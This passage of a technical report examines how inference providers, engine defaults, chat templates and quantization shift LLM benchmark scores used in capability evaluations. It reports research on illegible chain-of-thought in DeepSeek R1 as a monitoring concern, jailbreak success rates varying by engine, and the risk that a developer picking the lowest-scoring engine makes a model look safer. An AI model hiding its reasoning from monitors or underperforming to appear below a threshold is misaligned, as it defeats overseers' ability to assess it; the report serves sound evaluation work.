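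One provider can also offer the same model at two levels of quality. In August, DeepInfra's standard endpoint for gpt-oss-120b scored 97% and its faster "Turbo" endpoint scored 84%. A report that names only "DeepInfra" doesn't show which endpoint was used, though their scores differ by 13 points.

The index measures accuracy separately from reliability. In November, DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint scored 98% of the reference, but 31.6% of requests failed in Artificial Analysis' tests of speed and reliability. If an evaluator met that failure rate and scored every failure as a wrong answer, the result would drop to about 67% of the reference. Three retries would reduce failures to about 1% if each attempt failed independently. But overloads tend to last for a while, so quick retries may all fail.

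Price is a poor guide to quality. The cheapest endpoint for gpt-oss-120b, CoreWeave's, matched the reference, while the most expensive, Cerebras's, scored 8 points below it. Cerebras charges for speed and finishes a task in under a minute. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives a starker example. Of 28 endpoints, 22 scored between 95% and 99%, three had no score, and the remaining three scored 77%, 73% and 67%. The most expensive endpoint, at $34.52 per task, scored 67%, while the cheapest scored 96%.

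So most endpoints for that model were nearly as good as the reference, and a few were very bad. For Kimi K3, all eleven providers were between 95% and 101%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. An evaluator choosing a provider at random in November 2026 would usually have chosen well, a much better situation than in 2025. But the index is least informative about a model's first weeks, when the faults found in earlier comparisons were at their worst. Artificial Analysis adds a model only once enough providers serve it, and Kimi K3, released in July, was still waiting for its accuracy results when the index launched.

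The index also tests ordinary capabilities. If a provider matched the reference on academic questions but used a filter to block questions about pathogens, the index would not detect the filter.

### Identical questions, different answers

An endpoint with a good average may still give different answers to the same question from one call to the next. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how often this happens through OpenRouter. They had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British election manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, at temperature 0. The requests went to 33 providers. The researchers also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about a million classifications in all.

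Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time. When the researchers ran the same task on their own hardware, the results were perfectly repeatable.

The lower figure reflects a strict standard of 100 identical labels in a row. If every call had a 1% chance of producing a stray label, only about 37% of sentences would pass, so a model can fail this test on most sentences and still give its usual label nearly every time. The study measures consistency rather than capability. A model that gave the same wrong label 100 times would count as consistent, and an endpoint whose labels varied on borderline sentences could still have the right average.

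For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual providers, so restricting the run to one provider would have left most of it in place. For the other three, differences between providers contributed at least as much as variation within them. Using a single provider is worth doing, but on this evidence it does not make a hosted model's results repeatable.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) includes a smaller comparison of providers. The study needed a second provider for the probabilities, so it had two sets of answers from gpt-oss-120b to the same prompts, both generated by always taking the most likely token. The verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases (78%). On evidence that people had labeled as conflicting, the model wrongly took a side 48.3% of the time with the first provider and 38.8% with the second.

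The confidence intervals for those two rates overlap, and the study does not claim that the rates differ. The individual cases are stronger evidence of a difference. In 28 of them, the model took a side with the first provider and answered "conflicting" with the second, while only 5 moved the other way. If the differences were due to chance, moves in both directions should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 5 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The comparison covers only one model and two providers, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is, but it shows that a second AI model used as a grader can become stricter or more lenient when a router moves it to another host.

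### DeepSeek R1 and illegible reasoning

Many safety researchers hope to catch dangerous intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. This only works if the text is readable. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (NeurIPS), Arun Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often produced reasoning full of nonsensical phrases and random words before giving coherent final answers. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the illegible text helped produce correct answers. Jose discussed hidden messages and side effects of training among the possible explanations.

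Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, which sent the requests to a provider called Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had often used R1 through the same router and had rarely seen anything like the examples in Jose's paper. In April 2026, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Nostalgebraist used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond without their multiple-choice options, collected three answers to each, and had GPT-4o rate how illegible the reasoning was.

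Targon no longer offered R1. The first attempt did not fix a provider, and OpenRouter split the requests between Novita and Azure. Many of Azure's replies had no final answer, apparently because they reached the length limit. The final rerun used only Novita.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning rated 7 or worse | 20.3% | 0% |
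| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper gives 29.4% for the second row, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published files. Either way, the worst gibberish disappeared when the provider changed.

Novita's R1 was better at science as well as more readable, which suggests that Targon's copy was the one at fault. If Novita's had been more readable but worse at science, one could have argued that Novita had damaged the model's natural way of thinking. The gap of 4 points in fully correct answers could be chance with 300 answers on each side, but the difference in incorrect answers, 40.3% for Targon and 28.8% for Novita, is harder to explain that way. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, Targon's answers were incorrect 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. That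 comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it selects the questions on which Targon happened to do worst.

Both endpoints appeared to use the same 8-bit precision, so filtering by precision would not have distinguished them. Nobody has established what was wrong at Targon. DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 through its own API, so there is no official endpoint to compare them with.

The rerun convinced Jose that bad serving had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have run capability tests on several providers to find one that served the model properly, instead of relying on the labels OpenRouter displayed. He still thought some findings were interesting, including signs that models make some use of illegible reasoning. The garbled text may still have helped R1 more than no text would have, because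 the rerun only shows that R1 did better when it could write clearly.

Here a serving fault caused a false alarm by making the model look harder to monitor than it was. The error also passed peer review. The replies were fluent at the end, the scores were plausible, and the strange reasoning fitted a theory that many researchers already took seriously.

### Whether fixing one provider is enough

A router's default settings can ruin a comparison even if each provider's behavior stays the same from day to day. In logs from nostalgebraist's tests of another model, QwQ-32B, OpenRouter sent 90% of the requests in one run to Nebius and 10% to DeepInfra. In another run with the same configuration, it sent 85% to DeepInfra and 15% to Nebius. If Nebius's endpoint scored 10 points higher than DeepInfra's, this shift alone would change the average score by 7.5 points. OpenRouter also automatically reorders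 providers for requests that include tools, which most tests of AI agents use.

Hardly anyone disputes that an evaluator using a router should therefore fix one provider and turn off fallback to others. In the summer of 2026, AI safety researchers argued online about how much confidence this justifies. Pessimists hold that a provider can change its engine or precision without notice, that its labels are hard to check, and that only hardware under the researcher's control is safe. Price is not much help in choosing an endpoint either. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released at 16 bits, the most expensive endpoint on OpenRouter ran at 8 bits, a cheaper one at 16, and the cheapest at 8.

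Others thought this treated careful companies the same as careless ones. One researcher offered to bet $100 to $1 that, barring unexpected problems, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock would not degrade a model or swap it for another. Anthropic's documentation says that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. A company whose reputation depends on a model also has more to lose from serving it badly than a reseller competing on price.

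The replies included some odd observations about Claude, all from informal tests on one or a few prompts:

- On one prompt, Claude gave the right answer every time through Amazon Bedrock and only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own API.
- Claude Opus 4.6 put stray words such as "pigeons" before its answer to a simple question when the researcher reached it through OpenRouter, even with Anthropic fixed as the provider. Calling Anthropic's API directly did not produce them.

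Someone in the discussion suggested that the channels send requests to different types of chip, and that the difference becomes visible because a router tends to send successive requests to the same server, but nobody there tested this. A handful of prompts chosen for their strange results can't be used to estimate average scores. The channels could differ on one riddle and still have identical results on a benchmark of 500 questions.

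The researcher who had offered the bet replied that it concerned deliberate, unannounced changes, and that these looked like accidents. That distinction is fair when judging the companies' honesty, but it is less useful to an evaluator, because an accidental serving change lowers a score just as much as a deliberate one. Anthropic has disclosed bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

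An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and avoid having to trust a provider, but the largest models need eight or sixteen expensive chips. The expense is probably justified only when a score that would rule out a capability is close to the threshold. A cheaper compromise is to rent the chips briefly, run part of the test both on them and through a fixed provider, and use the provider for the rest only if the scores agree. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to run the same questions through two channels, such as the developer's API and a licensed cloud platform. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, since both may run the same faulty software, but a clear disagreement means that at least one of the scores cannot yet support a verdict.

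## Configuring the inference software

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own chips still has to choose an inference engine and configure it. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines, hosted platforms and routers in January 2026, although 44 had gone six months without an update. Their paper also contains the most thorough controlled test of how much the engine matters. The largest differences in that test came from default settings that an evaluator can correct.

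### Five engines, the same weights

The researchers ran five models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. The models had between 4 and 30 billion weights, and two were reasoning models. The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

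All other settings were the same across engines. Each engine ran 16-bit weights on an Nvidia H100 chip, handled one request at a time, and used greedy decoding (temperature 0). The researchers applied the chat template themselves so that every engine would receive the same prompt. They ran each configuration with twelve random seeds, and on three of the four benchmarks most configurations scored exactly the same all twelve times. The differences between engines were therefore mostly serving shifts.

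The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

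The median gap is about 3.3 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B had the widest gap, scoring 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama. Its final answer changed on 27% of the questions (more than 360). On GPQA Diamond, the same model's answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference.

The models ranked in the same order as with the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of five engines and four benchmarks. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond, where two models that were five questions apart on the reference swapped places.

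A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether a model stays on the same side of a capability threshold, which is a fixed level. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored lowest of the five models on GSM8K with the reference engine, and it was still last with Ollama, where it scored 16.6 points lower. If ruling out a capability had required a score below 70%, the model would have met that requirement only with Ollama.

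The choice of inference engine also affected safeguards. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get a model to comply with harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. About 52% of attacks succeeded with vLLM. Nearly all attacks on Llama 3.1 8B failed on every engine, so the effect may be small for well-protected models. The effect still matters for capability tests, where refusals lower the score.

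Pape and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the controlled conditions. On a different chip, Nvidia's L40, the widest gap on GSM8K was 17.2 points. The gaps were almost unchanged at a temperature of 0.7. Some differences persisted when engines handled four requests at once, though that test didn't include Ollama or llama.cpp.

The study didn't reproduce a busy commercial service with hundreds of simultaneous users. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and none of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability. The study is good evidence that the choice of engine can shift scores by several points, but its results can't be used to correct a frontier model's score on a virology or hacking test.

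### Defaults that an evaluator can correct

The two largest faults changed the prompt or the choice of tokens. In the first, Ollama added a second start token to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, whose chat templates already include one. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. The fault did not affect Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token.

The second fault was Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1. A repetition penalty lowers the raw scores of tokens that have recently appeared, typically by dividing positive scores by the penalty. A recently used token with a raw score of 22 drops to 20 and then ranks below any unused token that scores higher than 20. This can stop a model from repeating the same text endlessly, but solving a mathematics problem requires repeating the same numbers and names.

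The researchers corrected one default at a time and ran GSM8K again.

| Model and engine | Original score | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 74.30% | 82.64% (+8.34) | 75.97% (+1.67) | 84.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% (+7.35) | 73.54% (+11.67) | 78.47% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% (+4.70) | – | 78.47% |

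For Llama on Ollama, the two gains add up to 10.01 points, which would almost exactly close the gap to the reference. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.02 points, more than the gap, so the two faults probably overlap.

These two defaults account for nearly all of the large differences on GSM8K. Once LMDeploy's extra token was removed, every engine except Ollama scored within a quarter of a point of the reference on the DeepSeek model. The headline figure of 16.6 points therefore reflects what happens when nobody checks the settings. This is a realistic situation, since the researchers had taken steps to give every engine the same prompt and Ollama still changed it.

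*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* lists other defaults that vary just as much across five frameworks. By default, vLLM stops an answer after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face tools after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. Default temperatures for the same Llama model range from 0.6 to 1.0. An evaluator would soon notice that answers stop after 16 tokens but might never notice a wrong temperature.

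*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* also estimates how much matching the settings reduces the variance between frameworks. In tests of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, that variance was 0.00190 with each framework's defaults and 0.00074 with greedy decoding and all adjustable settings matched, so about 39% of it remained. This remainder is only a rough measure of the engines' own contribution, because engines and settings can interact, and models this small may be unusually sensitive.

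### Numerical effects that remain

Inference engines use several time-saving shortcuts that slightly change the arithmetic. Pape and colleagues switched them off one at a time to see how each affected the scores.

- **Prefix caching** stores the engine's work on the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of its additions and so the rounding. Turning this off raised DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.54 points with Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 with llama.cpp.
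- **CUDA graphs** record a sequence of operations on the chip and replay them as a unit. Turning them off often left the score unchanged. The largest changes on GPQA Diamond were a gain of 1.52 points for one combination of model and engine and a loss of 1.52 for another.
- **Tie-breaking** matters because 16-bit numbers are coarse enough for two tokens to have exactly the same raw score. The reference always picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy's parallel search picks one arbitrarily. When the researchers made LMDeploy follow the reference's rule, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 3.54 points.

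The researchers also compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found that no single layer caused the differences. Small differences built up through the model until a different token ranked highest. Even when switching off a shortcut left the total score unchanged, it changed some individual answers.

Much of the spread on GPQA Diamond could arise this way even if no engine is better than another. Suppose that a new engine flips 30 of the 198 questions between right and wrong, and that each flip is equally likely to go either way. The typical net change is √30, or about 5.5 questions (2.8 percentage points). With six implementations, the best and worst will often be several points apart. GSM8K has more than six times as many questions, so random flips change the score less, and the engines without a faulty default scored almost the same there.

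Repeating the test on the same engine does not remove this kind of shift, but adding more questions or a second engine helps. It also makes sense to choose the engine before seeing any scores, because a developer who tried all six and reported the lowest score could often make a model look a few points safer. Transformers had the best average rank in the study, but it ranked first alone in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

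### Tool calls that never reach the model

Tests of AI agents depend on more software than question-and-answer tests do. When a harness offers a model tools, the server software, which is separate from the model's weights, has to write the tool descriptions into the prompt. It then has to find the model's tool call in the generated text and turn it into a structured request that the harness can execute.

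Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 3 because the models' entries in the Ollama library did not list tool support. llama.cpp accepted the request with the same weight files. In its default configuration, vLLM rejected the request for both models the researchers tested on it, while SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text, which a harness may not recognise as a call.

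The researchers' harness retried each refused request, gave up, and saved a generic error message as if the model had written it, so the refused requests could easily have been mistaken for test results. Anyone who counted tool calls in the saved transcripts would have given Phi-3 and Gemma 3 a score of 0%, even though neither model had run. In a test of hacking ability, that score would seem to show that both models were well below the capability threshold.

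When Tang and Zheng described the tools in plain text instead, Phi-3 produced valid calls at an average rate of 38%. Gemma 3 4B did so on every turn it completed, but about half of its turns produced no response. The best method also depended on the model. Adding a text description to the normal tool request raised Llama 3.2's rate from 60% to 82%, but using only the text description lowered it to 44%, because Llama has its own format for tool calls.

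Inference engines can force a model to produce valid tool calls by blocking every token that would break the required format. With this restriction, each of the nine local models made a valid call in all eight attempts. But a model that has to call a tool on every turn can't signal that it has finished, and one of the weaker models ran for 869 turns before the researchers stopped it.

The models in this study were small, and each ran only eight times per setting, so the rates are rough. Phi-3's 38% has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 75%. The refusals are much firmer evidence because they happened every time with the version of Ollama the study used. Later versions may treat different models differently.

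### A faulty chat template

Large models have similar problems. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make vLLM match Moonshot AI's own API for Kimi K2. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The engineer's first run on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

The most damaging of the three causes was a prompt that ended after the user's message, without the markers that open the model's turn. Kimi's template needed a particular argument to add those markers, but the template code did not explicitly declare it, and vLLM discards undeclared arguments for security reasons. Without the markers, the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it.

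The second fault appeared when an earlier message in the conversation was empty. vLLM converted that message into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The third fault was in the parser, the program that looks for tool calls in the model's output. It required identifiers such as "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", the parser raised an error and discarded a usable call.

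After the fixes, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. More than 300 others still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component that blocks the names of unavailable tools. Part of the official service's performance therefore came from software that did not come with the weights. A skilled attacker could build something similar, so an evaluator judging the weights should test with an equivalent component.

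Compared with template faults like these, the wording of a question seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss's average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

### How small failures compound

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task. If each call has an independent probability *p* of failing in a way that ends the run, the share of runs that survive *n* calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 calls, 60.5% of runs survive at a 1% failure rate and 36.4% survive at 2%.

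Suppose a model served properly would complete 60% of such tasks. If 1% of calls failed fatally, it would score about 36%, and an evaluation with a 50% threshold would wrongly rule out the capability. Short tasks are affected much less, since a run of ten calls has a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal failure. The fault therefore lowers scores most on long tasks, which are usually the best evidence of a dangerous ability to act without human help.

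Most harnesses let a model retry after an error, which greatly changes the calculation. The table below compares no recovery with one retry per failed call, assuming the retry fails independently at the same rate. The last two rows use rates of badly formatted tool calls for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, taken from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. *K2 Vendor Verifier* found no such calls on Moonshot's own API.

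| Failure rate per call | 50-call runs that survive, no recovery | 50-call runs that survive, one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 98.0% |
| 4.5% (SGLang) | 10.1% | 90.4% |
| 12.8% (vLLM) | 0.1% | 43.9% |

Real results should fall between the two columns. A badly formatted call rarely makes a run fail by itself, but the retry isn't independent of the first attempt. Kimi K2 tends to copy the format of earlier tool calls in the conversation, so one malformed identifier makes another more likely. An evaluator can check this by counting how many failed runs ended with a tool error.

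### Lost context, reasoning and output

An agent also fails if it loses track of its own work, so the context window has to hold the instructions, the tool results and everything the model has written so far. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the engine sets its default window by the amount of memory on the graphics chip: 4,000 tokens below 24 gigabytes, 32,000 up to 48 gigabytes, and 256,000 above that. The documentation recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents. Two evaluators running the same model with the same command on the same version of Ollama could get windows that differ by a factor of 64 because their graphics chips have different amounts of memory.

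Some reasoning models also need to see their earlier working. MiniMax (2025) found that many users of its M2 model were sending back the model's answers and tool results after each step but leaving out its reasoning. The most widely used API format had no field for it. MiniMax compared scores with the reasoning kept and dropped:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
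| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The loss ranges from 2 to 23 points, so a harness that seems to work well on coding tasks may still be badly wrong for other kinds of agent test. These figures apply to a model that MiniMax built to keep using its earlier reasoning. A model trained to work without that reasoning might lose little or nothing.

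Epoch AI found three providers that cut answers off below their advertised output limit, even when the request asked for more. The token counts of the replies would have revealed this, but not the limit set in the harness. The reasoning effort setting also needs checking, since Azure's old version of vLLM ignored it without reporting an error. Running a few hard questions at low and high effort is usually enough, because the answers should differ clearly in length.

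Evaluators make mistakes with settings too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking to incorrect sampling settings. The company responded by making its API enforce a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode and check that each request included the model's earlier reasoning.

### Reproducing a known score

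The simplest test of a whole configuration is to reproduce a score that the developer has published. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 on rented chips, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings for context length, output limit, sampling and reasoning. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out configuration errors.

Trying to reproduce a GPQA Diamond score would expose a short output limit or a badly damaged prompt. The benchmark doesn't involve tool calls, so an evaluator who plans to run agents needs to reproduce an agent benchmark score as well. Moonshot AI released a set of checks with Kimi K2.6 that includes a tool-call test and a mathematics test with very long answers, which can expose faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

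The method also depends on knowing how the published score was produced, and many papers don't give enough detail. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and checked samples by hand. They identified 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight text models. Three quarters of these linked to code or a project page. Of the other 2,257, only 820 named the inference engine, so 1,437 papers, or 16% of the 9,018, had neither a link nor a named engine.

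The researchers conclude that authors rarely report the inference software. Their counts support a somewhat milder conclusion, since 3,860 papers (43%) had a code repository that listed the required software. But these lists may omit version numbers and usually don't record the settings. A reader could install the right engine and still run the model with a repetition penalty that the original authors had turned off.

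## Choosing the numerical precision

Evaluators who have a copy of the weights choose how many bits to use for each number, while those who rent an endpoint have to decide whether the provider's choice is acceptable. Carefully made 4-bit copies of larger models usually score close to the original. At 3 bits and below, many copies score much lower, especially on long tasks, so a low score from one of them is weak evidence that the original model is below a capability threshold.

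### How quantization works

The simplest method divides each weight by a number called the scale, rounds the result, and stores the integer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, give a general formula, which without its optional offset is:

q = round(w / s)

restored weight = s × q

Here *w* is the weight, *s* is the scale and *q* is the stored integer. A 4-bit integer has 16 possible values, from −8 to 7. The table applies the formula to four weights with a scale of 0.1.

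| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The fourth weight becomes zero. If a layer multiplied each of these weights by an input of 1 and added the results, it would get −0.21 with the original weights and −0.30 with the restored ones. A real layer adds thousands of such products, so many of the errors cancel, but the next layer still receives slightly altered numbers.

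One large weight can make the rounding worse for its neighbours. If the same group also contained a weight of 2.8, the scale would have to rise to 0.4 to fit it, which would round 0.12 to 0 and 0.33 to 0.4. Engines limit this by giving each small group of weights its own scale, and Lian and colleagues used groups of 128. Removing bits makes the steps coarser for every weight. With the rounding scheme used in *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), the average squared error grew about fourfold with each bit removed.

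Better methods use sample text, called calibration data, to choose how to round the weights. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and picks rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ uses the sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them to reduce their rounding errors.

Besides the weights, an engine can quantize the activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, and the attention cache, which holds results for all the earlier tokens so that the model can refer back to them. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Accuracy stayed close to the original when only the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and also when all three parts were rounded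 to 8 bits. With all three at 4 bits, it fell from 85.6% to 66.4%.

All of these methods round a finished model, which anyone with the weights can do. A developer can instead simulate the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Lian and colleagues tried this at 3 bits on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Their version averaged 68% on their benchmarks, compared with 65% for the best GPTQ version and 73% for the original model. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a 2-bit version of Qwen3-4B, trained on its own reasoning, that beat every 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B made with rival methods, even though Qwen3-8B is twice as large. An attacker with a small computer may therefore be able to run a more capable model than the results of ordinary rounding would suggest.

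### The developer's release as the reference

Some open-weight models are trained to run below 16 bits, so the low-precision version is the original, not a degraded copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI did the final stage of training with over 90% of the weights in a 4-bit format. The format uses 4.25 bits per weight because every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale. It reduces the larger model's file to about 65 gigabytes, from the 234 it would need at 16 bits. OpenAI's verdict that gpt-oss-120b was below its High level applies to this 4-bit version.

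DeepSeek V4 is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights belong to "experts", only a few of which process any one token. DeepSeek released the experts' weights at 4 bits and most of the others at 8. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, the training software kept a precise master copy of the experts' weights, rounded it to 4 bits, and expanded the result to 8 bits for the calculations. The expansion lost no information, because the 8-bit format covers a wider range of values. When the model generated practice answers during training, it ran on the same 4-bit weights that customers would later use.

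Storing either model's 4-bit weights at 16 bits would only put the same rounded values in a larger file. The right reference is therefore the developer's own release, whatever its precision. Serving a model at 4 bits changes its weights if the developer released it at 16 bits, but a provider that serves gpt-oss at 4 bits may be running it exactly as OpenAI published it. An evaluator who told a router to use only 16-bit endpoints could exclude the most faithful copies of gpt-oss.

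Converting a model from one 4-bit format to another can also damage it. The 4-bit floating-point numbers in these releases are unevenly spaced, while 4-bit integers are evenly spaced, so converting between them rounds the weights a second time.

### What a precision label leaves out

A label such as "fp8" means some numbers are 8-bit floating-point values. It doesn't show whether the provider also quantized the activations and the cache, how many weights share a scale, or what calibration data it used. The label can also be wrong for most of the model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile by the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that the model's configuration file lists the quantization method as "fp8" even though the experts are at 4 bits. DeepSeek's August 2026 version adds a separate entry for the experts, but software that reads only the main label will miss it.

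Lian and colleagues made five 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, the versions scored 50.0%, 70.0%, 73.3%, 80.0% and 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for the original. The four higher scores differ by at most three questions, which could easily be chance. The version that scored 50.0% was made by plain rounding without calibration. Its drop is probably a real loss, since it also scored 65% on a programming test, compared with 92% for the original.

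Calibration data can matter more than the quantization method. Lian and colleagues quantized the same model to 3 bits with GPTQ, and it averaged 28% when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% when calibrated on its own mathematical reasoning. A provider could describe either version as "GPTQ, 3-bit".

A quantized model with more bits is not always closer to the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that an 8-bit version of the chat model Yi-34B changed 36.4% of the answers the original had got right on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while a 4-bit AWQ version changed 3.4%. The 8-bit method quantized the activations as well as the weights. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations from five model families and also concluded that the number of bits alone does not determine how much performance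 is lost.

### Losses by precision, model size and task

The table shows part of Lian and colleagues' main comparison. Each figure is an average over six reasoning benchmarks or three general ones. Each benchmark had 100 questions (30 for AIME) and was run once at temperature 0.

| Model and method | Reasoning, 16-bit | Reasoning, 4-bit | Reasoning, 3-bit | General, 16-bit | General, 4-bit | General, 3-bit |
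|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 72.5 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 63.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | 74.8 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 68.7 |

None of the 4-bit losses on reasoning exceeds a point or two, which is too little to mean much with samples this small. At 3 bits, AWQ lowered the small model's score by 26.8 points on reasoning but only 3.4 on the general tests, so an evaluator who checked the copy with a general knowledge test would have missed most of the loss.

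Tests of tool use can reveal losses that don't show up in the average reasoning score. The 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B matched the original on reasoning but scored 47.3% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, compared with 55.9% for the original. The 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 31.4%, compared with 52.1% for the original. At 4 bits, both models lost less than 2 points.

At 2 bits, a model's accuracy depends heavily on its size and the difficulty of the task. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, measured 17.2% accuracy on MATH-500 for a 2-bit Qwen3-8B and 65.0% for a 2-bit Qwen3-32B. The larger model scored close to its 16-bit version on school mathematics and basic science questions, but its accuracy collapsed on AIME 2026.

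**Long agent tasks** are the most relevant case for tests of autonomous hacking or research. The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 software engineering tasks, which take an agent about 150 tool calls each on average. Kim compiled DeepSWE results for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Some are from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, and the rest are from Kim's own tests.

| Version | Bits per weight | Tasks solved | Share of 16-bit result |
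|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Unsloth's tests) | 16 | 45.7 | 100% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 41.0 | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 42.5 | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 29.0 | 63% |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 11.0 | 24% |
| Original (Kim's tests) | 16 | 44 | 100% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 47 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 46 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 33 | 75% |

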